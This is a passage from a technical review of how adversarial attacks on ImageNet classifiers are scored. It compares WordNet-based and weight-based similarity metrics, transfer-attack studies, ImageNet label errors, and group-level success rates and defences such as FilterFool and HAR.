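Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already mapped this pattern as a graph, with an arrow from one class to another whenever most images of the first received the label of the second. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows pointed to a single class. Their algorithm does not choose these classes in advance. They suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a shift in one fixed direction carries many images into them.

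Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured the effect with a stronger universal attack. They recorded the share of altered images that received the single most common label:

| Network | Share with the most common label |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 82% |
| ResNet-152 | 86% |
| VGG-19 | 93% |
| Three vision transformers | 64% to 79% |

Without an attack, each class would receive about 0.1%. (Vision transformers are a newer kind of network that doesn't use the convolutional filters found in the others.) The most common label on GoogLeNet and VGG-19 was brain coral. When Ye and colleagues fed each network the perturbation alone, as if it were a photograph, the network again gave its most common label.

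Their explanation relies on neural collapse, the tendency of a network late in training to produce almost the same last-layer features for every image of a class. If the images of a class hardly differ at that layer, a pattern that shifts one of them will shift the rest. As evidence, they computed the perturbation from one image per class instead of fifty, and the fooling rate fell by less than one percentage point on all six convolutional networks. But their attack works directly on the last-layer features, so it may concentrate the labels more than earlier universal perturbations did.

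A recurrent class is enough to explain a high QI-Wup, even if the perturbation does not favour distant classes. If every fooled image is relabelled as brain coral, all of them count except those from the few classes similar to brain coral. GoogLeNet's fooling rate under the original universal perturbation was 78.9%, so new labels unrelated to the old ones would give a QI-Wup of about 75%. The score also depends on which class recurs. If it were a dog breed, the change would be mild for all the other dogs in the test set.

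The attacker can often choose the class. Ye and colleagues aimed universal perturbations at ten randomly chosen classes on VGG-16, and the network gave the chosen label to between 73% and 84% of the images. The figure for brain coral was 94%. An attacker could therefore raise or lower QI-Wup somewhat by choosing a different target, with little change in the fooling rate.

### When meaning and weights disagree

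QI-Wup counts DeepFool's change from mixing bowl to eggnog as damage because a drink and a bowl have almost nothing in common in WordNet. QI-Vis does not, because their similarity in GoogLeNet's weights is 0.25, well above the threshold. The two metrics differ in the same way on the two DeepFool changes from the previous section, which have Wu-Palmer similarities of 0.35 and 0.46 and weight similarities of 0.17 and 0.23. Both weight similarities are unusually high for a network in which 95% of pairs are below 0.1.

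Mopuri and colleagues explain that a network learns about its classes only from pictures, so classes that look alike can end up with similar weights even when their meanings are very different. They attribute the weight similarity of 0.137 between yurt and alp partly to shape and partly to the sky and landscape in both sets of photographs.

*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) linked the classes with the most similar weight vectors in eight networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and some of the links were odd. In one network, coral reef was linked to rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs, and to bolete, a mushroom that grows in clumps as corals do. In another, robin was linked to stage, perhaps because some instruments and stage equipment resemble the branches on which robins are photographed. QI-Vis would probably class a robin labelled as a stage in that network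 as a mild mistake. The metric measures similarity with the weights of the network it tests, so if the network has learned poor templates, its odder mistakes can be classed as mild.

Classes can also be close in meaning but look different. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, give the example of an orchid and a sunflower, which are both flowers. They compared five WordNet-based measures and five visual ones on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The WordNet measures ranked the pairs of classes in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). The visual measures, which ranged from pixel differences to which classes trained networks confuse, averaged only 0.17. The choice of formula therefore probably matters less for QI-Wup than the choice of visual measure does for QI-Vis. But all five WordNet measures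 use the same hierarchy, so their agreement is not evidence that the hierarchy is right.

QI-Wup and QI-Vis also rank the networks differently. ResNet-152 had the lowest QI-Wup of the four and the highest QI-Vis, while GoogLeNet had the second-lowest QI-Wup and the lowest QI-Vis. Taken at face value, these scores mean that attacks push ResNet-152 towards classes that are close in meaning but far apart in its weights. Mopuri and colleagues call this interesting but do not explain it.

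The fixed threshold may be partly responsible. Mopuri and colleagues chose 0.1 based on the similarities in GoogLeNet, then applied it to all four networks, each of which has its own weights. If ResNet-152's weight vectors are generally further apart, fewer of its pairs reach 0.1, and the same label changes produce a higher QI-Vis. They defend the metric by noting that a given pair's similarity varies little between the networks, with an average variance of 0.0006. That corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.024 from the mean, which is enough to move a pair across the threshold, from 0.11 to 0.09. The average is also weak evidence about pairs near the threshold, because the great majority of pairs are far from it.

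*Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) gives some evidence that weight similarities depend on the type of network and the length of training. Filus and Żarski followed six networks over 400 passes through the training images. The similarity of the closest classes peaked after about 15 passes in convolutional networks and about 40 in transformers, then declined as the weight vectors became closer to perpendicular. These networks were smaller and had 100 classes, so the study doesn't settle whether the same holds for ResNet-152. Recomputing QI-Vis with a separate 95th-percentile threshold for each network would test the explanation directly. Filus and Cruz-Duarte reject weight similarity as a common standard for comparing different networks because each has its own structure, but this objection doesn't apply to comparing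 several attacks on one network.

### The targeted versions

Mopuri and colleagues also adapt both metrics to targeted attacks, replacing the pre-attack label with the attacker's target $t_i$:

$$\mathrm{QI\text{-}Wup\text{-}Targeted} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{Wup}(t_i, \mathrm{post}_i) < T_s]$$

QI-Vis-Targeted does the same with Vis and $T_v$. The idea is that an attacker who wants a beagle and gets another hound has largely succeeded. If 30 of 100 images reach the target, 20 reach a similar class and 50 end up elsewhere, the targeted success rate is 30% and QI-Wup-Targeted is 50%.

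In the untargeted version, a high score means a strong attack, but in the targeted version it means that most images ended up far from the target. One minus the targeted score is the share of images that reached the target label or a similar one, which is never lower than the targeted success rate.

The formula also ignores the original label. If the image shows a Norfolk terrier and the target is Norwich terrier, an attack that changes nothing scores 0, the best possible result for the attacker. Restricting the score to targets dissimilar to the original label would avoid this. Mopuri and colleagues offer the targeted versions as an extension but report no experiments with them.

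### Defects of WordNet similarity

Jiang and Conrath (1997), in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, pointed out that WordNet's makers did not design it for computing similarity, and that some parts of it may be unsuited to direct measurements of distance. One reason is its uneven depth. Counting the root as 1, Filus and colleagues find golden retriever at depth 18, garbage truck at 12 and coral reef at 8. Their paths, together with WordNet's entries for tabby cat and seashore, give these similarities:

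| Pair and depths | Lowest shared ancestor | Wu-Palmer similarity | Counted at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever (18), tabby cat (16) | carnivore (12) | 24/34 = 0.71 | no |
| coral reef (8), seashore (6) | geological formation (4) | 8/14 = 0.57 | yes |
| garbage truck (12), coral reef (8) | object (3) | 6/20 = 0.30 | yes |
| golden retriever (18), garbage truck (12) | whole (4) | 8/30 = 0.27 | yes |

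Under QI-Wup, labelling a coral reef as a seashore counts as semantic damage, but labelling a dog as a cat does not. As in the invented tree, similarities are higher in the more finely divided branch, which here is the mammals. Two breeds as deep as the golden retriever whose closest shared ancestor is "dog" (depth 14) still score 28/36, or 0.78.

Wang and Hirst (2011), in *Refining the Notions of Depth and Density in WordNet-based Semantic Similarity Measures*, compared the depth of two words' lowest shared ancestor with people's ratings of the word pair. The rank correlation was 0.38 for ancestors at depth 5 or deeper, but only 0.09 for those nearer the root, which was not statistically significant. They then replaced each concept's depth with the share of WordNet concepts at that depth or closer to the root. This brought Wu-Palmer similarity nearer to the human ratings on all three data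 sets, but the best correlations rose by less than 0.02.

Some of the mismatch comes from relations that the hierarchy leaves out. People gave software and computer a similarity of 8.5 out of 10, although the two share no ancestor in WordNet except the root. The hierarchy records what kind of thing something is, but not what people use it with, where they find it, or what it looks like. *Combinaison d'information visuelle, conceptuelle, et contextuelle pour la construction automatique de hierarchies* (2013) notes that a whale is 7 nodes from a human in WordNet and 11 from a shark. Biology supports that order, but someone judging photographs would probably find it much more understandable to mistake a whale for a shark than for a human.

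Filus and Cruz-Duarte add that distant classes often have exactly the same similarity. For example, the lowest shared ancestor of a golden retriever and many manufactured objects is "whole". The similarity in each case is 8 divided by the sum of the two depths, so objects at the same depth tie. If these objects lie between depths 8 and 13, hundreds of classes share just six values, from 0.26 to 0.31. These ties don't affect QI-Wup, since all six values are far below 0.7. They do matter when the least similar class is used as a target, because the choice among tied classes then depends on how the sorting program orders them.

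The last difficulty is matching labels to WordNet entries. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, but researchers using other datasets have to match the labels themselves. WordNet's default entry for the CIFAR-100 label "plate", for example, is home plate, the base on a baseball field, so Filus and colleagues had to change it by hand to the dish in the pictures. Correcting entries by hand is slow and prone to error when a dataset has thousands of labels.

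### A weighted distance

*I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses WordNet differently, to compare classifiers. Its maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition is meant to find the photographs on which two classifiers disagree most, so that people need to check only a few. This requires a measure of disagreement that distinguishes a chihuahua labelled as another dog from one labelled as a watermelon.

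They give each link in WordNet a weight that halves with every level, $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is the depth of the upper end of the link, and add up the weights along the shortest path between two labels. With the root at depth 0, two labels at depths $d_1$ and $d_2$ whose lowest shared ancestor is at depth $a$ are separated by

$$2^{2-a} - 2^{1-d_1} - 2^{1-d_2}$$

Wang and colleagues illustrate the distance with two water birds and two structures. The WordNet positions of the four classes reproduce their figures:

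| Pair and depths | Lowest shared ancestor | Links on the path | Wu-Palmer similarity | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drake (14), American coot (14) | aquatic bird (10) | 8 | 20/28 = 0.71 | 0.0037 |
| fountain (6), church (8) | structure (5) | 4 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.0859 |

Counting links puts the fountain and the church half as far apart as the two birds. Wu-Palmer similarity gives both pairs the same score when the root is at depth 0. With the root at depth 1, it rates the fountain and the church slightly closer, at 0.75 compared with 0.73 for the birds. QI-Wup with a threshold of 0.7 would count neither label change as damage. The weighted distance puts the fountain and the church about 23 times as far apart as the birds, and Wang and colleagues report that people in an informal test also thought the birds were much closer.

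The distance between two labels depends mainly on the depth $a$ of their lowest shared ancestor. When neither label is an ancestor of the other, the distance is at least $2^{1-a}$ and less than $2^{2-a}$. So any two classes that share an ancestor at depth 6 are closer than any two whose lowest shared ancestor is at depth 5, however long the paths below it.

This makes the distance depend even more on WordNet's uneven depth. Coral reef and seashore are 0.42 apart and golden retriever and tabby cat are 0.0019 apart, so confusing the first pair would count as about 225 times as severe as confusing the second. The exaggeration did little harm in the MAD competition, which used only the order of the distances to pick 30 images for each pair of classifiers. A score for attacks would normally average the distances, so a few changes between classes high in the hierarchy would outweigh hundreds between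 animals. Wang and colleagues say that their distance does not yet fully reflect how people understand image labels.

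## How many successful ImageNet attacks land on a similar class

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues collected 289,244 cases in which an altered image fooled a network. They looked up each new label in WordNet and in the network's ranking of classes for the original photograph. About 71% of the new labels were among the network's top five classes for the original photograph, and 84.6% of the altered dog pictures were labeled as another kind of dog.

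### Attacks made on one network and tested on another

All of these cases are transferred attacks. An attacker who can't see the weights of network B can't run PGD or CW on it directly, but can run the attack on network A, whose weights are available, and then show the altered image to B. If B mislabels it too, the attack has transferred.

Ozbulak and colleagues used seven networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-Base and ViT-Large. The experiment used only the 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly.

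Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) had already produced the altered images for *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. For each photograph, they picked a random wrong class and used PGD or CW to push network A's prediction towards it. After every step, they tested the image on the other six networks and saved the smallest perturbation that changed each network's label. If an attack failed, they tried again with another random class, up to five times.

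Seven networks form 42 pairs of A and B, so two attacks on 19,025 photographs give about 1.6 million combinations. The attack transferred in 18% of them, so each photograph appears in the results about 15 times on average. Easily fooled photographs appear more often.

Since the targets were random, the attacker's choice of target can't explain why so many new labels were close to the old ones. Network B rarely gave the target label and usually gave some other wrong label. The random targets also limit what the study can show about attacks in general, because when PGD runs directly on a network with a random target and succeeds, the new label is that random class.

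### Where the new labels landed

Ozbulak and colleagues found that 71.1% of successful attacks changed the label to a class already in the top five predictions for the original image. The correct class always ranks first in those predictions, which leaves four wrong classes in the top five, and a random wrong label would be one of them 0.4% of the time. For the top three, the observed share was 59.6%, compared with 0.2% by chance. The top-five share was almost the same for PGD (71.5%) and CW (70.5%).

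The text reports 215,717 top-five cases, which is about 75% of 289,244, not 71%. The supplement doesn't explain the difference, but its separate results for PGD and CW combine to 71.1%. A count of 205,717 would match that figure, so the printed count probably has one wrong digit.

For the comparison with WordNet, Ozbulak and colleagues grouped the classes by shared ancestor and counted how often the new label stayed in the original group. Large groups have an advantage here. In a group of $n$ classes, a random wrong label stays in the group with probability $(n-1)/999$, which gives the baselines in this table:

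| Group | Classes | New label in the same group | Random wrong label | New label in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 72.8% |
| Artefact | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 70.2% |
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Device | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 68.7% |
| Vehicle | 66 | 56.2% | 6.5% | 75.0% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Primate | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% | 70.4% |
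| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Organisms have the highest rate in the table, 90.0%, but this is only about twice their baseline. The 56.8% rate for primates is 30 times its baseline, so it is much better evidence that the new labels are similar to the old ones.

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that, after a successful attack, the new label stays in the original label's group more often for organisms than for artefacts. The rate is nearly the same for the two branches as a whole, but it differs between the smaller groups inside them. Canines and devices have nearly the same number of classes, yet the rate is 84.6% for canines and 33.7% for devices. The gap in rates between felines and mechanisms is even larger.

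Mechanisms almost never received the label of another mechanism, but 63.8% of their new labels were in the top five. The classes that networks rank as most similar to a mechanism are evidently not other mechanisms, so a low rate within a WordNet group doesn't always mean that the new label was dissimilar to the original. WordNet's groups can also contain classes that don't belong together. Volkov and colleagues used WordNet to divide ImageNet's classes among annotators, and had to revise many of the groups by hand for this reason.

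Dogs and their relatives make up 13% of the photographs but 18% of the successful attacks. About 16% of all successful attacks change one canine class to another. The main result doesn't depend on canines, though, since the top-five share is still about 70% without their photographs.

Networks' errors also tend to stay within a group when nobody attacks them. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) describes a test of ResNet-18 on 253 ImageNet classes in ten broad groups, such as birds and cars. The network chose the right class 71.2% of the time, and a second version trained to choose only the group was right 96.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two versions were trained differently, but it suggests that most ordinary errors stay within the group. The high rates under attack may therefore reflect confusions that the networks already had. To test this,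 researchers could compare errors with and without an attack on the same networks and groups.

### How the design may favour nearby classes

Ozbulak and colleagues set the perturbation limit as high as 38 out of 255 to obtain many transferred examples. This is more than twice the maximum of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Most images needed much less than the limit. In samples from seven pairs of networks, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues found that the saved PGD perturbations averaged about 15 to 20.

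With so loose a limit, an image's label may change even without an attack. The same researchers added random noise to the photographs, or shifted all pixel values by the same amount, within the limit of 38. After repeated tries, at least one of the seven networks changed its label for 9,615 photographs, about half of the total. Some of the transferred attacks may therefore have worked largely by acting as noise.

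Stopping at the first success probably matters more than the limit. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes, as DeepFool does, will usually end in a neighbouring class. With more steps, some of the labels might have changed again to a more distant class. Running every attack for the full 50 steps and recording the final labels would show how much stopping early affects the share that land on a similar class.

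Successful attacks also disproportionately involve photographs whose runner-up class is almost as probable as the top class. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues divided the second-highest probability for each photograph by the highest, then compared the tenth of the photographs with the largest ratios to the tenth with the smallest. PGD attacks made on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-50 on 69.2% of the first group and 7.4% of the second. When an attack succeeds, the new label is most likely to be the runner-up.

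About 61% of the successes came from three of the seven networks, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG-16, which are the oldest designs apart from ResNet-50. For organisms, the top-five share ranged from 86.8% on AlexNet to 55.6% on ViT-Base. Weighting the seven networks equally would lower the overall figure for organisms only from 72.8% to 70.7%, but the range suggests that the result may not carry over to newer networks. The rate for canines is steadier, between 80% and 91% on every network.

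### When is a wrong label plausible?

Ozbulak and colleagues ask what separates an adversarial success from a "plausible misclassification", and whether an attack should count as successful if the new label closely resembles the old one. They contrast mistaking one brown dog breed for another with misreading a road sign and causing a car accident. They don't propose a rule, but suggest that researchers study the question separately for different threats. In their conference poster, they are more definite and describe most of the transferred errors as "genuine misclassifications that semantically make sense".

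The results support that description for narrow groups such as primates, but not for broad ones, where a dog labelled as a spider stays among the organisms and a canoe labelled as an ambulance stays among the vehicles. The top-five result is also weak evidence of plausibility, because a network's top five can include an odd class, as with the poodle and the seat belt. Ozbulak and colleagues didn't ask people whether the new labels seemed reasonable.

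Even a plausible error can be a success for the attacker. All seven networks classified every photograph correctly before the attack. If a network can distinguish a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier and a small change to the pixels makes it confuse them, the attack has worked. The similarity of the two breeds affects how much harm the error does. But this argument assumes that the original label was right and the new one is wrong, which isn't always true in ImageNet.

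### Overlapping classes and wrong labels

Some pairs of ImageNet classes mean the same thing. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, cite "laptop" and "notebook", and "sunglasses" and "sunglass". They ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the training images for several such classes. It labelled 35.8% of the "laptop" images as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook".

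The class "tiger cat" is worse because it contains striped house cats, South American wildcats and tigers. OpenCLIP labelled 57.2% of its images as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and 6.9% as tiger cats. An attack that changes "tiger cat" to "tabby" raises the fooling rate and the within-group rate for felines, but the new label may be at least as good as the old one.

People also have difficulty telling some similar classes apart. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) identifies several pairs of classes for which annotators consistently accepted both labels on images of either class. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) had people assess a model's mistakes and concluded that ImageNet tests vastly underestimate the accuracy and robustness of convolutional networks.

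In other cases, one class contains another, although the organisers meant to prevent this. A "tusker" is any animal with tusks, so an African elephant is a tusker. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) accepts "tusker" for an image labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse, because a tusker might be a boar. Wu-Palmer similarity and cosine similarity can't make this distinction, since both give the same score in either direction.

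Estimates of the number of wrong labels have risen. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an earlier error rate of 5.83%, about half the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in August 2026. Their 12% consists of roughly 6,000 images:

| What the new annotation found | Images |
|---|---|
| One valid label, different from the original | 2,763 |
| Several valid labels, none of them the original | 1,387 |
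| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 |

ImageNet's labels are especially unreliable for wild animals. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a review, carried out with ecologists, of 13,450 images in 269 classes, most of them wild animals. The review found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and more than 90% in some classes. Many of the classes were ambiguous or overlapped. Since animals have the highest within-group rates in the attack study, some of the attacks on animal images may have replaced one doubtful label with another.

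The corrected labels are uncertain too. Kisel and colleagues found that more than one relabelling study had reviewed about 57% of the validation images, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the full validation set. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators revisited images for which GPT-4o's predictions differed from their own careful relabelling. For about half of those with a single label, they adopted the model's label or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues warn that their annotators were not wildlife experts and that the model predictions shown to them may have influenced their choices.

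The 12% error rate probably doesn't apply to the 19,025 photographs in the attack study, because all seven networks had to agree with the original label, which should have removed many mislabelled images. Selecting images that models get wrong instead increases the share of mislabelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images difficult for models, have wrong labels.

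Requiring all seven networks to agree is less effective at removing photographs with several valid labels, such as those of a desktop computer with its monitor. Earlier relabelling efforts estimated the share of such photographs at between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues' figure of a third is much higher, partly because they initially tried to label every visible object.

Two classes can be interchangeable even when a model's prediction matches the label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* notes that more accurate models can pick the expected label from two equivalent ones by exploiting biases in how ImageNet was labelled. An attack that changes the prediction from "laptop" to "notebook" may disrupt only the model's use of these biases, without affecting its ability to recognise a portable computer.

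Ozbulak and colleagues used the original labels, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 289,244 changes produced another valid label. Checking each new label against Volkov and colleagues' annotations would give an estimate. The scoring rule for those annotations accepts any valid label for an image, along with any class equivalent to it. Probably few of the changes between dog breeds produced a valid label, because Norfolk and Norwich terriers, for example, are different breeds even though they look similar.

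## Counting only errors that cross into another group of classes

If "laptop" and "notebook" name the same object, the simplest remedy is to merge them before counting. Several researchers have taken this idea further. They divide all the labels into groups and count an attack as successful only if the new label belongs to a different group from the old one. If $g(c)$ is the group of class $c$, the group-level success rate is

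$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[g(\mathrm{pre}_i) \neq g(\mathrm{post}_i)]$$

Like QI-Wup, this rate can't exceed the fooling rate. The fooling rate is higher by the share of images whose label changes to another class in the same group.

### FilterFool and its eleven groups

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) divides ImageNet's classes into eleven WordNet-based groups taken from *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. The largest are devices (172 classes), dogs (130), and implements, containers and miscellaneous objects (117). The smallest is birds (59). The others are clothes, structures and furnishings, other mammals, vehicles, food and plants, invertebrates, and a group for reptiles, fish and amphibians. The dog group must include wolves and foxes, since ImageNet has only 120 dog breeds.

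Their attack, FilterFool, imitates a photo-editing filter, such as one that sharpens details, while also fooling the classifier. The part of its loss that steers the label out of the group is

$$\sum_{c \in G}\max(z_c, 0) \; - \; \max_{c \notin G} z_c$$

where $G$ is the group of the original label and $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Lowering this loss pushes down every positive logit in the group and raises the strongest one outside it. Suppose the logits are 12 for Norfolk terrier, 10 for Norwich terrier, 4 for beagle and 1 for truck. The loss is 26 − 1 = 25. Swapping the two terriers' logits would satisfy an ordinary untargeted attack, but this loss would still be 25.

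Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attacks on 3,000 images, three per class. The table gives success rates for images made to fool ResNet50, first on that network and then on AlexNet, which the attacks had not used:

| Attack | ResNet50, label | ResNet50, group | AlexNet, label | AlexNet, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 37.4% | 51.2% | 27.3% |
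| SparseFool | 99.0% | 39.0% | 17.6% | 8.7% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 40.0% | 59.2% | 38.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 40.5% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| SemanticAdv | 89.0% | 40.6% | 77.0% | 49.6% |
| FGSM, least likely label | 85.0% | 52.6% | 41.4% | 21.1% |
| P-FGSM | 100% | 89.8% | 17.2% | 8.3% |
| Iterative FGSM, least likely label | 100% | 96.9% | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| FilterFool, detail enhancement | 100% | 100% | 52.3% | 28.7% |

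The first six attacks are untargeted. SparseFool changes only a few pixels, EdgeFool enhances details, and ColorFool and SemanticAdv change colours. On ResNet50, SemanticAdv has the lowest label-level rate of the six and the highest group-level rate, though the latter is only very slightly above that of iterative FGSM.

An attack that replaced each label with a random wrong one would move it into another group 89.7% of the time, given the sizes of the groups. P-FGSM, which targets a randomly chosen unlikely class, has almost exactly the same rate. When DeepFool changes a label, the new label is in another group only 36% of the time.

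Dogs contribute to this gap but are not its main cause. DeepFool changed the label of 352 of the 390 dog images to another kind of dog. Those 352 make up 11.7% of all the images, while 62.5% of all the images received a new label from the same group.

FilterFool's 100% is less impressive because it is the only attack in the table whose loss uses these eleven groups. Two other results from Shamsabadi and colleagues are more informative. On QI-Wup, FilterFool and the attacks aimed at unlikely classes do more damage than the rest. When FilterFool's loss instead treats every class as its own group, ResNet50 keeps the correct label in its top five for 81.4% of the images, compared with 2.6% under the group loss.

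FilterFool's advantage shrinks on other networks. On AlexNet, SemanticAdv and ColorFool both cause more errors that cross into another group of classes, though they also change the images more. FilterFool, in turn, changes images more than attacks that strictly limit the size of the change. In a test with 33 people, 83% of the answers reported no difference between a FilterFool image and an ordinary filtered one, but this comparison doesn't measure how much either image differed from the original photograph.

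### Errors with and without an attack

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call errors that cross into another group "hierarchical adversarial examples". An error qualifies if the classifier labels the original image correctly, the altered image looks the same to a person, and the new label belongs to a different group (a "coarse class"). They used CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and CIFAR-100, which has twenty groups of five classes.

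They compared errors with and without an attack on the same networks, which Ozbulak and colleagues had not done in their study of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 84% of an ordinary network's errors stayed in the right group without an attack, and 80% did under PGD. About 47% of random wrong labels would do so. For CIFAR-100, they report 34% without an attack and 37% under PGD, against 4% by chance. However, their accuracy figures for the same network imply about 25% under attack rather than 37%, so the CIFAR-10 result is more reliable.

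Untargeted PGD made the CIFAR-10 network mislabel every image, which raised the share of all images placed in the wrong group from 1% to 20%. Ma and colleagues conclude that PGD images are no more effective at causing coarse errors than unaltered ones, but this is true only among images that the network mislabels.

### Testing the border directly

A low group-level success rate may mean that the network is hard to fool into choosing a class from another group, or that the attack wasn't aimed at one. To distinguish these explanations, Ma and colleagues built a stricter test that targets each class outside the original group in turn. An image passes only if every attempt fails.

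On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 80% of images in the right group under untargeted PGD, but none passed the stricter test. A network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, scored 87% on the weaker test and 72% on the stricter one.

The weaker test can rank defences in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues trained two small networks, one of them with a loss that also penalised predicting the wrong group. Under untargeted PGD, the weaker test, the network with the penalty kept 87.4% of images in the right group and the other kept 84.1%. On the stricter test, the network with the penalty scored 22.3% and the other 77.4%. The group-level rates in the FilterFool study are therefore useful for comparing attacks, but the low rates are not evidence that ResNet50 is robust at the borders between groups.

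### Training networks to resist coarse errors

Ma and colleagues also proposed a defence, the hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network. One network chooses the group, and a separate network for each group chooses the class within it. The probability of class $y$ in group $z$ for image $x$ is the product of the two outputs:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

If the first network gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.9 and the vehicle network gives "truck" 0.5, the final probability of "truck" is 0.45. Each network goes through adversarial training separately, so the first can specialise in the borders between groups. The table shows the share of images that passed the stricter test at a perturbation limit of 8. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for the original and altered images.

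| Dataset | Groups | Adversarial training, single network | Adversarial training, HAR | TRADES, single network | TRADES, HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | 5 | 42.2% | 52.3% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 24.0% | 24.4% | 28.8% | 28.9% |

Ma and colleagues also call the improvement on CIFAR-100 significant, but they ran the stricter test there on only 1,000 images, and the gains of four images and one image could easily be chance. The 21 small networks have about 103 million parameters in total, four times as many as the single network. With adversarial training, HAR's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 48.5%, compared with 58.6% for the single network. The design does seem to help, though, when there are few groups.

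More recent work on CLIP, an image-text model, also trains for robustness at several levels. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version trained only against attacks on individual classes. Under attack, that version chose the right class 37.6% of the time and the right group 47.2% of the time, averaged over 15 datasets. Adding the groups to the training raised group accuracy to 55.4% but class accuracy only to 38.2%, so robustness between groups can improve a good deal with hardly any change in robustness between individual classes. The full method, which represents the class tree in a curved space, reached 42.7% for classes and 57.1% for groups.

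### How much more it takes to cross a border

Some classifiers choose a group first and then a class within it. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) built one with eight groups (fish, birds, reptiles, clothes, food, vehicles, electrical devices and dogs) covering 393 ImageNet classes. They count a coarse attack as successful if it changes the group, and a fine attack as successful if it changes the class but not the group.

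Success rates were similar at the two levels. DeepFool reached 100% at both, while PGD reached 100% for groups and 95.7% for classes. Perturbation size differed more. DeepFool changed images by an average of 0.45% of their L2 norm to reach a new group and 0.20% to reach a new class within the same group. For PGD, the figures were 2.6% and 0.8%. Reaching a new group therefore took roughly two to three times as large a change. The ratio might be smaller on the full ImageNet list, because leaving out 607 classes removes many that lie between the groups.

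One of their examples also raises the problem of photographs with several valid labels. Their own attack changed the predicted label of a picture from "vehicle" to "clothes" by shifting the network's attention from the car to the person inside. The metric counts this as a coarse error, even though the person is presumably wearing clothes, which would make both labels valid.

### More abstract labels and a relative success rate

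In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate adversarial images from a text description instead of altering a photograph. They argue that getting a classifier to label a great white shark as a tiger shark is too easy. In their harder test, the description names both the class and a broader WordNet category, and the attack succeeds only if the classifier's label falls outside that category.

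Generated images have no original photograph and therefore no pre-attack label. Hu and colleagues solve this by having the generator produce a similar, non-adversarial partner for each image. Their relative success rate is

$$\frac{\text{pairs in which the partner is classified correctly and the adversarial image is not}}{\text{pairs in which the partner is classified correctly}}$$

Suppose a classifier recognises the partner in 80 of 100 pairs and mislabels the adversarial image in 40 of those 80. The rate is 50%. It excludes the other 20 pairs so that the attack isn't credited for pictures that were simply bad. A mislabelled adversarial image may no longer show a shark, so Hu and colleagues also measure how closely the two images match.

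Here are their average rates on six networks for images made with the help of ResNet50 and DeCoWA, a technique for improving transfer:

| Method | Original ImageNet label | Broader category |
|---|---|---|
| InSUR (their method) | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| SD-NAE | 61.7% | 26.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| VENOM | 31.4% | 28.1% |
| AdvDiff | 27.5% | 3.2% |

SD-NAE falls from second place to fourth, and MI-FGSM rises from third to first, although MI-FGSM's images differ much more visibly from their partners than InSUR's do. MI-FGSM's rate also goes up, which would be impossible if both columns were based on the same images. The two tests use different descriptions and different attack goals, so the drops in the other rows don't measure the effect of the stricter count alone.

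### Moving the border

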